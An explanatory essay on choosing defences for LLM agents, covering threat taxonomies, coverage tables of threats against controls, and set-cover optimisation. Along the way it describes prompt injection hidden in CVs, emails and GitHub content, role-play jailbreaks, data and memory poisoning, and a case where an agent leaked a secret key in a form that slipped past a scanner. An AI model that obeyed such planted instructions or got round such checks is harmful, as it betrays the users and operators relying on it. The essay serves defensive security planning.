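# When more detailed threat analysis of LLM systems stops changing the choice of defences

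## Threats, controls and the three decisions that threat analysis can inform

Threat analysis is the part of security work in which a team lists the ways a system could fail or be attacked and works out what to do about them. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, divides this work into four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the result is good enough. For systems built on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, the list of things that could go wrong keeps growing. Security organisations and academics publish threat taxonomies, which are organised lists of possible attacks and failures. Some, such as OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2025), are deliberately short, while others have hundreds of entries. The available defences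 fall into far fewer groups. Anyone choosing defences therefore has to decide how much of the list to work through first and how finely to divide it.

### From a model to an agent

An LLM takes in text and produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A developer builds an application from it by putting standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's input. If the application does nothing else, a bad output only puts bad text on a user's screen.

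The application becomes an agent once software acts on the output. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes an agent as a program that repeatedly prompts the model, processes the reply, calls the function specified in the reply, and puts the result into the next prompt. The functions are the agent's tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a code interpreter. Memory is whatever the program stores between steps or sessions and includes in later prompts. Permissions determine what the tools may access or change.

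The first version of a recruiting assistant might use a model to score CVs that a recruiter pastes in. The next version might fetch CVs from a mailbox, store which candidates each manager liked, and book interviews through an account on the personnel system. The model may be the same, but a wrong output can now cause the assistant to send emails and change records.

Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, grade systems on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 4. A level 0 system answers one request with one response, and they rate its risk as minimal. Level 2 systems call tools under preset logic. A level 4 system plans, acts and learns continuously, and they rate it "very high risk; hard to audit". These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they don't account for what a system has access to or is allowed to do. An agent that plans freely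 but can only read public web pages may do less damage than a simple one that approves payments.

### The main threats

Many of the security problems peculiar to LLMs arise because the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as a single run of text, and nothing in the model marks which parts are commands and which are data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases, where a programmer can use a parameterised query to guarantee that the database engine treats whatever a visitor typed as a value and never as a command. LLMs have no equivalent, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this weakness.

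Prompt injection exploits this property. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a customer tells a bank's chat assistant to drop its earlier instructions and print them out, and it does. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in something the model will read and doesn't need to touch the application. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

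A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. In role-play, a common method, the user asks the model to speak as a character who has no rules, then asks that character for the forbidden content. A single message can be both an injection and a jailbreak, because the first term describes the attack's route and the second its purpose. NIST notes that attackers also use jailbreak techniques inside indirect injections.

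Data poisoning happens before the model is released. The attacker plants or alters training examples, for instance to create a backdoor, a phrase that switches on behaviour the attacker wants. Publishers sometimes distribute training sets as lists of web addresses, and NIST points out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Memory poisoning happens while the agent is in use. In an OWASP scenario, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule to a travel-booking agent until its memory records chartered flights as free, and then books flights without paying.

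Supply-chain compromise reaches a system through a part that somebody else made, such as a model, a software library, a tool or a ready-made prompt. OWASP cites Amazon's Q coding agent as an example. An attacker added a prompt to the agent's code repository instructing it to wipe the user's machine, and Amazon unknowingly published the prompt in an update that went to thousands of developers. The prompt failed to run as intended.

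The boundaries between these types are partly a matter of taste. For example, NIST classifies data poisoning and poisoned models under supply-chain attacks, while other taxonomies list them separately.

### How the control families work

A filter checks text going into or out of a model. The crudest filters look for known bad phrases, and David C warns against relying on them because an attacker can keep rephrasing. Better ones use a second model to classify the text. NIST cautions that attackers can fool these classifiers too, and that a classifier may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards. Chu (2026) writes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that input and output filtering "covers" an LLM without memory or tools, which is hard to reconcile with NIST's caution. Filters are convenient, though, because a developer can usually add one without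 redesigning the system.

A sandbox runs the model's code or tools in an isolated environment, which limits what the text can cause without changing the text itself. OWASP recommends a container with no access to sensitive resources or the wider network, caps on processor time and memory, restrictions on system calls, and a reset after every tool run to remove anything an attacker leaves behind. Sandboxes are weak when the agent must be able to perform the harmful act, as when an attacker wants an email sent and the agent's job is to send emails.

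Privilege separation is meant for that case. The designer divides permissions so that the component reading untrusted content cannot take sensitive actions by itself. NIST mentions using several models with different permissions, or putting a narrow, well-defined interface between the model and the untrusted source. David C passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. In the recruiting assistant, one model could read the CV and return only a number from 1 to 10, while a separate component that never sees the CV books the interview. The applicant's hidden line could still get the model to return a 10, but it could not make the model open the personnel system.

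*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, gives an example of what happens without such a division. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses them to modify contracts and approve payments. No alarm goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate, because a trusted agent carried out every step. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a trusted party that an outsider manipulates into misusing its authority.

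Those logs are part of monitoring, which means recording and examining what a system does in order to detect harm and respond to it. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and every tool call. Failed calls are especially worth checking, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to make an injection work. But someone has to know what normal activity looks like and react in time, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents can work faster than people can watch them.

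Some useful measures fall outside these four families. Safety training changes the model so that it refuses harmful requests or prioritises the developer's instructions over text in documents. Human approval holds an action, such as a payment, until a person confirms it, but attackers can flood reviewers with requests until they approve carelessly, which OWASP lists as a separate threat. Signed components carry a cryptographic signature that lets whoever installs a tool or model check that it comes from its stated publisher and that nobody has altered it since. A signature would have helped little in the Amazon case, because the bad prompt went out in the publisher's own update. Peer review of prompts, which OWASP also recommends, would have been more likely to catch it.

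*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) groups defences differently, into input filtering, architectural modification, runtime control, training-time mitigation, governance and multi-agent defence.

### Preventing, limiting and detecting

A control can prevent an attack from succeeding, limit the harm when it does succeed, or detect it so that someone can respond. Suppose an email arrives with a hidden instruction to forward the month's invoices to an outside address. A filter that catches the instruction prevents the attack. If the filter misses it, privilege separation limits the harm because the model that reads the mail cannot send any. The model may still write a misleading summary, but it cannot forward the invoices. Monitoring detects the attempt when the log shows that the model tried to call a function it does not have.

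*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), which models attacks on an LLM-based healthcare assistant, divides prevention further. Stronger login checks make it harder for an attacker to reach the point of attack, whereas guardrails on prompts make it harder to exploit that point after reaching it. The paper separates both from measures that limit damage, such as narrowing the range of data the assistant can see. OWASP sorts its advice into proactive, reactive and detective steps, but rather loosely. For example, its "detective" steps against memory poisoning include limiting the spread of knowledge from unverified sources, although this does not detect anything. It seems safer to judge a control by what it would do during a particular attack than by its label.

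Since no current defence stops every injection, NIST suggests that designers may assume some will get through. Designers who assume this would put less emphasis on filters, which try to block injections, and more on sandboxes and privilege separation, which limit the damage.

### Choosing, configuring and accepting

Threat analysis can inform three decisions. The first is which controls to choose, such as whether the recruiting assistant gets a filter, a sandbox, or a split between reading and booking. The second is how to configure each control, including which file formats the filter unpacks and which log pattern raises an alarm. The third is whether to accept the remaining risk and run the system.

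The standard name for that remainder is *residual risk*, which NIST's glossary first defines as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". As a quantity, it is the expected harm with the chosen controls in place, calculated by multiplying how often each kind of attack would still succeed by the harm each success would do, then adding the results. A team that finds the figure too high can add controls or decline to deploy. David C says that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for an LLM. The Australian Signals Directorate goes further and tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which comes close to deciding in advance whether to accept the remaining risk.

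The same detail about a threat can matter to one decision and be irrelevant to another. Suppose the recruiting team splits "indirect prompt injection through a CV" according to how the applicant hides the instruction. NIST lists several techniques: placing it in a part of the document that people do not see, encoding it in a format such as Base64 and asking the model to decode it, or planting a short instruction that sends the model to another page for the rest. The split between reading and booking works the same way against all of these, because it does not depend on recognising the text. The filter's settings change, because it has to extract invisible text and decode Base64. The sandbox's settings also change, to block web access that a model scoring CVs does not need. The estimate of residual risk changes if most attempts turn out to use a technique that the filter misses.

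The answer also depends on what counts as one control. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) maps LLM threats to the control families of SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. It maps both prompt injection and jailbreaking to "system and information integrity" and "access control". Within those families, its example controls are input validation and least privilege for prompt injection, system monitoring and integrity checks for jailbreaking, and access enforcement for both. Telling the two threats apart could therefore help a team choose among individual catalogue entries, but not among families.

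The question therefore has to be asked about one system and one menu of controls at a stated level of detail. The team starts with a list of threat types, notes which controls it would choose, and then splits the threat types into narrower ones. The question is when further splits stop changing the chosen controls, and how the team could know this without doing all the splitting first. Past that point, more splitting doesn't help with choosing controls, though it may still help with configuring and accepting.

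The claim under test is that, beyond some point, more detailed threat analysis of LLM systems stops changing the choice of defences and serves mainly to estimate residual risk. In its favour, Nagaraja and Bahsi found in their healthcare case that conventional intrusions, attacks on the model and manipulated prompts often merged into a few dominant paths through shared choke points, where one control can obstruct many attacks.

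Chu takes the opposing view that broad labels hide differences that call for different controls. For example, the label "adversarial inputs" can cover both a mathematically tuned change to the model's input and a planted document that corrupts an agent's memory. Hardening the model helps against the first attack, but the second calls for controls on the memory. A team that stopped refining at that label could choose a defence that addresses only one of the two.

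## Building the table of threats against controls

A coverage table has a row for each threat type and a column for each control, and each cell records what the control does about the threat. To build one, a team picks a threat taxonomy, merges duplicate entries, lists the controls it could deploy, and fills in the cells. The work is mostly clerical, but the first three steps involve choosing how finely to divide the rows and columns, which can determine whether a few controls appear to deal with many threats.

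### Picking a taxonomy

The example here is an office assistant that reads its user's email and web pages, keeps a memory between sessions, sends email and runs code. Several published lists describe threats it could face, but they cover different kinds of system. According to Vectra AI's *AI agent security*, a guide from a security company, OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications covers a model that answers questions inside an application, and OWASP directs readers to its agentic list once the model uses tools, carries memory across sessions and causes effects elsewhere. The office assistant does all of these, so the agentic list is the better starting point. The division between the lists isn't strict, though, because the LLM list includes "excessive agency", roughly giving a model more power to act than it needs, which rose from sixth to third place in the 2026 edition, dated 4 August.

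The lists also vary a lot in length. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* has 13 types of vulnerability, and OWASP's agentic guide has 17 threats. *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems published by the American non-profit MITRE, has 178 entries. Part of the difference is due to scope, because ATLAS includes what attackers do beforehand, such as reading a company's technical blog to learn which models it uses. Few teams choosing defences for an office assistant need a row for that in their table.

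Another part may be what researchers study. The 13 types come from a review of 85 papers, 66% of which concern attacks on the model's inputs, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks. Only 4.7% concern the agent's actions, such as tool misuse and sandbox escapes. A taxonomy drawn from this literature could easily divide prompt attacks more finely than tool misuse, regardless of which is more dangerous. The same review found 3.9 attack papers for every defence paper, which may be one reason threat lists are longer than lists of controls.

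### Merging duplicates

OWASP analyses what it calls an enterprise copilot, a system much like the office assistant, and applies six of its 17 threats to it. Five of the six include an example that begins with an indirect prompt injection. These attacks end in a poisoned memory, a calendar invitation that carries private data to the attacker, a link that leaks data, corrupted customer records, or a payment to the wrong bank account.

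These could be five threats or one, depending on whether the team divides attacks by how they get in or by what they do. A team deciding where to put a filter could reasonably merge them, but a team deciding which actions need approval could not. In the payment example, the assistant gives the user false bank details and the user makes the transfer, so no restriction on the assistant's permissions would prevent the transfer.

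It therefore seems safer to begin by merging only entries that describe the same threat under different names. Malicious tool descriptions are a good candidate. An agent reads a short description of each tool to decide when and how to use it, and an attacker can put instructions or false claims in that text. OWASP files this attack under abuse of the protocols that connect agents, and MITRE files it under tool poisoning, so a table that simply combined the two lists would include it twice.

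Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, faced the same problem with a larger table. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. For each of the 1,430 cells, they recorded whether insurers publicly claimed to cover the threat, excluded it, left it unclear or took no position. They acknowledge that the count of 55 partly reflects how finely they split the threats. For example, insurers almost always treat direct and indirect prompt injection together, and "AI worms" are largely a way for indirect injection to spread. Ten of the 55 threats came from a draft OWASP list.

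Leung and colleagues kept the detail for two reasons. Insurers refer to the OWASP and MITRE lists, so merging entries would have made the table harder to trace back to those lists. Also, two threats that look alike to a security engineer may fall under different policies, one under cyber insurance and the other under cover for fraud by social engineering. Both are good reasons for an insurance study, but the second doesn't help a team choose between a filter and a sandbox, because threats that fall under different policies may still be duplicates in a table whose columns are controls.

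After merging, suppose the office assistant's team has five rows:

- **Injected instructions:** commands hidden in an email or web page that the assistant reads.
- **Malicious tool descriptions:** commands or false claims in the text that tells the assistant what a tool does.
- **Poisoned memory:** a false or hostile entry that the assistant stores and uses in later sessions.
- **Unsafe code:** code that deletes, leaks or damages something when the assistant runs it.
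- **Runaway resource use:** loops or oversized tasks that run up costs or slow other systems.

One attack can fit several rows. An injected instruction might cause the assistant to save a malicious memory entry or run a destructive script. To avoid counting everything under injection, the team assigns harm done through code to the unsafe-code row and harm done through stored entries to the memory row, however the attack started.

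### Listing the controls and filling in the cells

The columns should contain only controls that the team could deploy. A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't retrain it, so hardening the model belongs in the provider's table. Some controls aren't available to anyone. In its advice on rogue agents, OWASP says that an LLM does not yet have a cryptographic way to prove its own integrity, and recommends controlled hosting and regular testing instead.

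The office assistant's team has six controls to choose from. The filter checks incoming email and web pages. Privilege separation with approval separates reading from sensitive actions and holds outgoing email until the user confirms it. The sandbox isolates code and caps its running time, memory and spending. Memory-write rules restrict which sources may add to the assistant's memory, for example by accepting only what the user has stated directly. Signed tools have a signature that covers their code and description. Monitoring records inputs, tool calls and costs, and raises an alarm when they look wrong.

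To fill in a cell, the team imagines a specific attack and traces what the control would do to it. They then mark the cell "prevents", "limits", "detects" or "nothing".

| Threat | Filter | Privilege separation with approval | Sandbox with resource limits | Memory-write rules | Signed tools | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | Prevents | Limits | – | – | – | Detects |
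| Malicious tool descriptions | – | Limits | – | – | Prevents | Detects |
| Poisoned memory | – | Limits | – | Prevents | – | Detects |
| Unsafe code | – | – | Limits | – | – | Detects |
| Runaway resource use | – | – | Limits | – | – | Detects |

The empty cells need as much thought as the full ones. The filter has only one mark because it checks only incoming mail and web pages. Tool descriptions arrive when someone installs a tool, and the assistant retrieves old memories from its own store, so neither passes through the filter. A team could add checks at those points too, but they would be a different filter with its own marks in the table. MITRE lists validation of the inputs and outputs of an agent's tools and data sources as a separate control.

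Privilege separation with approval has a mark in each of the first three rows because the user has to confirm a message before the assistant sends it. That check applies whether the instruction to forward the user's mail to a stranger came from a web page, a tool description or an old memory. The control has no mark against unsafe code, because a script can wipe a folder without sending anything. The team could also require approval for every script, but users might then approve scripts without reading them.

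Monitoring has a mark in every row, but the team does not count it as covering any of them. An alarm about a forwarded email, for example, usually comes after the email has gone. Monitoring also applies to nearly every threat, so if it counted, every row would look covered and the table would not help the team choose other controls. The advice in OWASP's table of mitigations includes some form of logging, monitoring or auditing for 15 of the 17 threats, but explicit sandboxing for only two, code attacks and supply-chain compromise.

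People will disagree about some cells. Leung and colleagues had three people code every cell independently, discussed the disagreements, and gave any cell still in dispute the more cautious code. The same rule would suit a security team. If two engineers can't agree that a control prevents an attack, they would mark the cell "limits" or leave it empty.

### From 17 threats to six playbooks, or 98 measures

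The office assistant's table is small enough to check by eye. OWASP's agentic guide applies the idea on a larger scale, assigning its 17 threats to six "playbooks", or sets of recommended measures. At first sight, this strongly supports the view that a few defences deal with many threats.

| Playbook | Threats assigned to it | Measures in it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning manipulation | Goal manipulation; untraceable actions; misaligned and deceptive behaviour | 11 |
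| Memory | Memory poisoning; cascading hallucinations | 20 |
| Tools and supply chain | Tool misuse; privilege compromise; code attacks; resource overload; protocol abuse; supply-chain compromise | 22 |
| Identity and privilege | Privilege compromise; identity spoofing; protocol abuse | 19 |
| Human oversight | Overwhelmed reviewers; manipulation of users | 13 |
| Multi-agent systems | Poisoned communication; human attacks on multi-agent systems; rogue agents | 20 |

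Fifteen threats have one playbook each, while privilege compromise and protocol abuse have two, which makes 19 links in all. The guide's introduction to the mitigations mentions five playbooks but then lists six. Its mapping table assigns protocol abuse to two playbooks, but the threat appears in neither playbook's heading, so someone who worked only from the headings would conclude that OWASP offered no mitigation for it. But both playbooks contain a relevant measure, one on sandboxing tools that agents call through such protocols and one on flagging chains of tool calls that spread from agent to agent.

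A bigger problem with reading "17 to 6" as a finding about defences is that, apart from the two threats with a second playbook, the mapping reproduces OWASP's own grouping of the threats. OWASP sorts them with six questions, such as whether the agent relies on stored memory and whether it works with other agents, and wrote one playbook for each question. Each playbook collects measures against related threats, and those measures may have little else in common. In the playbook on tools and the supply chain, for instance, rate limits don't help against a forged component, and signatures don't stop an endless loop. The mapping would have been many-to-few even if every threat had needed its own defence.

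Counting the measures inside the playbooks gives a very different ratio. The playbooks list 105 measures as top-level bullet points, or 98 without word-for-word repeats, which is almost six for every threat.

The repeats are worth a look. Six measures appear identically in the playbooks on reasoning manipulation and human oversight:

- checking that the agent's goals stay consistent
- counting its requests to change them
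- keeping tamper-proof logs
- looking for anomalies in its decisions
- recording when people overrule it
- flagging decisions that someone first refused and later approved

The seventh repeat is a memory measure that OWASP printed twice in a row, presumably by accident.

Many other measures recur in different words. Two separate entries in the tools playbook recommend logging tool calls. Rate limits appear in the playbooks on tools and on multi-agent systems, and expiring permissions in those on tools and on identity. Five of the six playbooks include some kind of second approval, by a person or by another agent. Monitoring appears throughout, and nine of the 19 measures in the identity playbook consist mainly of watching for odd behaviour, with separate entries for unexpected role changes, repeated failed logins and departures from an agent's past conduct. Grouping all 98 measures by how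 they work would probably leave filters, sandboxes, privilege separation, monitoring, approval, authentication and a few others.

So OWASP's 17 threats correspond to six playbooks, 98 measures or perhaps eight families, and none of these counts is wrong. *Secure Agentic AI Frameworks* (Aurelius and Vitruvius, 2026) similarly maps the protection of agents onto the SP 800-53 catalogue and arrives at 33 controls in 14 families. An author could quote the 33 to stress how much work security takes, or the 14 to stress how little the details matter.

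### What to count as one control

The office assistant's table depends on the same choice. Its sandbox covers two threats only because it comes with resource limits. If the team used separate columns for isolation and resource limits, isolation would cover only unsafe code and the limits would cover only runaway use. MITRE's entry for segmentation includes sandboxes, isolated containers and limits on how often an agent calls its tools. In July 2026 MITRE added a separate entry for limiting the time, memory, retries and spending of an AI workload. A third, older entry covers limits on how many queries a user can make. Privilege separation with approval also combines several controls. MITRE has separate entries for tool permissions, for restricting tool use when the agent is handling untrusted data, and for human approval.

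Bundling can also go too far. If the team bought all six controls from one supplier and listed them as a single "secure agent platform", the table would have one column with a mark in every row. It would not show which controls address which threats.

A workable rule is to treat anything the team would adopt, pay for and switch off as a unit as one control. Most container software sets isolation and resource caps in the same configuration, so the office assistant's team can reasonably count them as one. Approval is less clear, because a team could separate privileges without asking the user to confirm anything. If the team is seriously considering that, it should give approval its own column. It has to keep the same columns when it later splits the rows. Otherwise it can't tell whether a change in the result came from knowing more about the threats or from recounting the controls.

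### How MITRE's catalogue has grown

ATLAS lets us see how a list of controls changes as the list of threats beside it grows. MITRE calls the threats techniques and sub-techniques, and the controls mitigations. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives the totals for September 2025, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives those for November. Vectra AI quotes the release notes for the July 2026 release, which MITRE published in August.

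| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Threat entries per mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 4.3 |
| November 2025 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 4.4 |
| July 2026 | 101 | 77 | 37 | 4.8 |

The threat entries grew by 59% in under a year and the mitigations by 42%, so the ratio of threats to mitigations rose only slightly. The mitigations would not have grown if the existing controls could handle any number of new threats. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report similar proportions for a phase of joint work with companies that ended in April: more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, and more than ten new mitigations. They add that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases, so any totals will quickly go out of date.

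However, MITRE's mitigations are narrower than the control families, so several new mitigations can belong to one family. Vectra AI lists seven mitigations specific to agents, and judging by their numbering, MITRE added all of them after September 2025. Four limit what the agent and its tools have permission to do, which is privilege separation. The other three are human approval, segmentation (a form of sandboxing) and the validation of inputs and outputs (a form of filtering). At least one of the other additions, "AI Red Team", isn't really a defence, because it refers to a group that attacks the system to find its weaknesses. MITRE needed new entries for controls when it extended ATLAS to agents, but it does not seem to have needed many new kinds of control.

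The links between mitigations and techniques are more informative than the totals, because each link is a filled cell in a coverage table. In a copy of MITRE's data from November 2024, the first five mitigations in the catalogue had 25 links to techniques in total. By July 2026 the same five had 58. Some of the new links are to threats that are new to the catalogue. For example, MITRE now also lists withholding technical details from the public as a mitigation against attackers who want to learn which tools an agent has.

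Other links come from splitting an old threat. Model hardening, which means training a model to withstand hostile inputs, went from two links to eight. Six of the eight are for a technique called "Craft Adversarial Data" and its five sub-techniques, and MITRE gives the same one-sentence explanation for all six. The split therefore added five rows with the same mark for hardening. It's hard to know how much weight to put on this, since someone may just have copied the technique's entry to its sub-techniques.

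The same split did matter for other controls. MITRE links query limits to only two of the five sub-techniques, in which the attacker improves an input by repeatedly testing it on the model. It links access controls on stored models to a different one, in which the attacker needs the model's internal details. Someone comparing query limits with access controls therefore needed at least some of the sub-techniques, although someone considering only hardening could have ignored all five.

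### Vague controls and unproven marks

A vague column can spoil a coverage table because it seems to apply to every threat. MITRE links access controls on models and data to at least 19 techniques, and for one of them the entire explanation is "Access controls can prevent exfiltration." That is true of some access controls and some routes for stealing data. OWASP's advice on defending against goal manipulation includes "planning validation frameworks", which two engineers could interpret in completely different ways. A column called "secure design" would have a mark in all five rows of the office assistant team's table.

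A simple remedy is to write a sentence in each cell that names the mechanism and the step of the attack where it acts, such as "The user must confirm any message to a new address, so a forwarded invoice waits for approval." If nobody can write such a sentence, the cell should stay empty. This also helps catch controls that are specific but in the wrong place, like a filter on incoming mail credited with stopping poisoned tool descriptions.

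The other common error is to treat a mark as evidence that the control works, when it records only that the control is supposed to act on the threat. In the November 2024 copy of MITRE's data, all 25 of the links counted above are tagged "almost-certain", which a hurried reader could take to mean that the control will almost certainly stop the attack. But the tag can hardly be a measurement of how well each control works, because it is the same for hiding technical documents, hardening a model and limiting queries.

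A mark in the table can be misleading, as a case in MITRE's catalogue shows. Claude Code Action is a coding agent that responds to activity on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It could run its command-line processes in a sandbox from which the designers had removed the system's secrets, but its file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox. Researchers put hidden instructions in GitHub content, and in a test setup the agent used that tool to fetch a secret access key. It then printed the key without its usual prefix, so GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets did not detect it. A coverage table for this agent could have accurately marked both a sandbox and an output filter as present, even though neither stopped the attack.

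Signed tools have the gap seen in the Amazon case. Vectra AI describes an email tool for agents that worked properly for 15 versions, then in the sixteenth began sending a hidden copy of every message to an attacker. Checking for the usual publisher's signature would not have stopped that version. "Prevents" in the office assistant's table therefore covers only attacks in which someone other than the publisher alters the tool.

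Leung and colleagues handle the equivalent problem in insurance well. They mark a threat as covered when an insurer claims in its public materials to cover it, but they repeatedly warn that the insurer may not pay under the actual contract, so they treat their count of covered threats as an upper limit. In ordinary computer security, teams often colour in a chart of attack techniques to show which ones they can detect. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) has begun to move past these simple marks, and its *Blog Posts* describe a method for measuring how deep and effective that detection is.

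A team without such measurements can at least record whether each mark comes from its own test, a supplier's claim or an engineer's guess. Empty cells are usually more trustworthy than marked ones, because people have little reason to understate what a control does. If a row has no marks except for monitoring, the team has found a gap it can address before working out the smallest set of controls that covers the remaining threats.

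## Finding the smallest set of controls that covers the table

Once the table is complete, the task is to find the fewest controls that together act on every threat. Computer scientists call this a set cover problem, where each control represents the set of threats it acts on. Solving the problem again after splitting a threat shows whether the extra detail changes the choice of controls.

### Solving the office assistant's table

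The office assistant's team counts a threat as covered if a control prevents or limits it, but not if a control only monitors it. Only the sandbox covers unsafe code, so every covering set must include it. The sandbox also covers runaway resource use. Privilege separation with approval is the only control that covers all three remaining threats, which are injected instructions, malicious tool descriptions and poisoned memory. These two controls therefore cover the table, and no other pair does. Without privilege separation, the team would need four controls: the sandbox, the filter, signed tools and memory-write rules.

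The smallest set of controls may not be the cheapest. To account for cost, each control i is given a cost wᵢ and a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the team adopts the control and 0 if it doesn't. The team minimises the total cost, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. For each threat, the variables of the controls that act on it must add up to at least 1. If every cost is 1, the total is just the number of controls adopted, as in the version without costs.

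Suppose the team estimates these costs, in weeks of work:

| Control | Threats it covers | Cost | Cost per threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with resource limits | Unsafe code; runaway resource use | 3 | 1.5 |
| Filter | Injected instructions | 2 | 2 |
| Signed tools | Malicious tool descriptions | 3 | 3 |
| Privilege separation with approval | Injected instructions; malicious tool descriptions; poisoned memory | 9 | 3 |
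| Memory-write rules | Poisoned memory | 5 | 5 |

The pair costs 12 weeks and the set of four costs 13, so the pair is still the best choice, though only just.

A common shortcut for larger tables is the greedy method:

1. Divide each control's cost by the number of still uncovered threats it would cover.
2. Adopt the control with the lowest result and cross off its threats.
3. Repeat until every threat has a control.

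If all controls took the same number of weeks, the greedy method would pick privilege separation first, because it covers three threats, and then the sandbox. With the weeks given above, it picks the sandbox first, at 1.5 weeks per threat, and then the filter, at 2. Privilege separation would now cover only two more threats, which raises it to 4.5 weeks per threat, so the method picks signed tools next, at 3, and memory-write rules last. These four narrower controls take 13 weeks in total, one week more than necessary.

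With n threats, the greedy result costs at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n times as much as the cheapest solution. That factor is about 2.3 for five threats and 5.5 for 135. No known method solves every large set-cover problem exactly in a reasonable time, but this is rarely a problem for a security team. A person could check all 32 combinations of five controls by hand, and standard optimisation software can usually handle much bigger tables.

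### When splitting a threat changes nothing

For any threat t, let K(t) be the set of controls that act on it. A selection of controls covers t if it includes at least one member of K(t). Now suppose the team splits t into several parts and leaves the other rows and all the columns alone. Exactly the same selections cover the table before and after the split if two conditions hold:

1. Every control in K(t) acts on every part.
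2. For at least one part, no control outside K(t) acts on it.

Any selection that covers the old table includes a control from K(t). By the first condition, that control acts on every part of t, so the selection also covers the new table. Conversely, any selection that covers the new table must cover the part named in the second condition. Only controls in K(t) act on that part, so the selection includes one of them and covers t. The same selections therefore cover the table before and after the split, and their costs haven't changed, so the cheapest selection is also the same.

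Algorithm designers use the same reasoning to shrink set-cover problems. *Design by Measure and Conquer, A Faster Exact Algorithm for Dominating Set* (2008) gives a rule that deletes item B if every set containing item A also contains B, because covering A will also cover B. *Recent Advances in Practical Data Reduction* (2020) credits Weihe with this rule and a second one, which deletes a set if another set contains everything in it. The two rules alone greatly reduced the size of problems on large public transport networks.

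These rules also solve the office assistant's table if all controls cost the same. The sandbox is the only control that acts on unsafe code or runaway use, so one of those rows can go. Privilege separation acts on everything that the filter, signed tools and memory-write rules act on, so those three columns can go too, leaving the sandbox and privilege separation. If costs differ, the rule for removing columns is safe only when the control that stays costs no more than the one it replaces.

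Splitting injected instructions by carrier (web page, email, image or calendar invitation) is a harmless refinement. Privilege separation acts on all four because the approval step does not depend on the carrier. If the filter also extracts text from images and reads invitations, all four new rows have the same two marks as the old one. Both conditions then hold, and adding more carriers with the same marks would not change that.

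If the filter can't read images, the first condition fails. The set of four narrower controls no longer covers the table, because none of them acts on instructions inside an image. But the team had chosen the pair, which is still the best choice. In general, a chosen set remains the cheapest if it covers every part and the second condition holds. Any set that covers the new table then also covers the old one, so it can't cost less than the set that was cheapest there. A team that has already chosen its controls therefore only needs to check that they cover the new rows and that the second condition holds for one of those rows.

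When the second condition fails, the old choice still works but may cost more than necessary. Suppose the team had started with one row that combined injected instructions and malicious tool descriptions. Only privilege separation acts on both, so every covering set would have had to include it. Splitting the row would let the filter cover injected instructions and signed tools cover malicious tool descriptions, perhaps at a lower total cost.

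How the team fills in the table partly determines which condition fails. If the team marks a control against a broad threat only when the control acts on every version of that threat, the first condition always holds, and splitting the threat can show that fewer controls would suffice but can't reveal gaps. If the team marks the control after considering one typical attack, splitting the threat can reveal gaps.

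### Two kinds of poisoned memory

The office assistant's table has a gap of this sort. When the team marked privilege separation as covering poisoned memory, it was thinking of a stored entry that makes the assistant do something, such as forward every invoice to an outside address. But an attacker could plant a false statement that a supplier's contract has expired. When the user asks about the supplier, the assistant repeats the statement without sending anything that the user would have to approve.

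The team should therefore split the row in two:

| Threat | Privilege separation with approval | Memory-write rules |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned memory that triggers an action | Limits | Prevents |
| Poisoned memory that only distorts answers | – | Prevents |

Privilege separation covered the original threat but does not cover the second part, so the first condition fails. The sandbox and the memory-write rules are now both required. Privilege separation covers the two remaining threats, so the smallest covering set grows from two controls to three.

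The change is larger when measured in weeks of work. The three controls take 17 weeks. Since the team now needs memory-write rules anyway, the only other threats that privilege separation covers are injected instructions and malicious tool descriptions, and the filter and signed tools cover those in five weeks instead of nine. The covering set that takes the least work is now the sandbox, the filter, signed tools and memory-write rules, at 13 weeks. Adding one row to the table has brought in three controls and removed privilege separation, which had seemed the most important.

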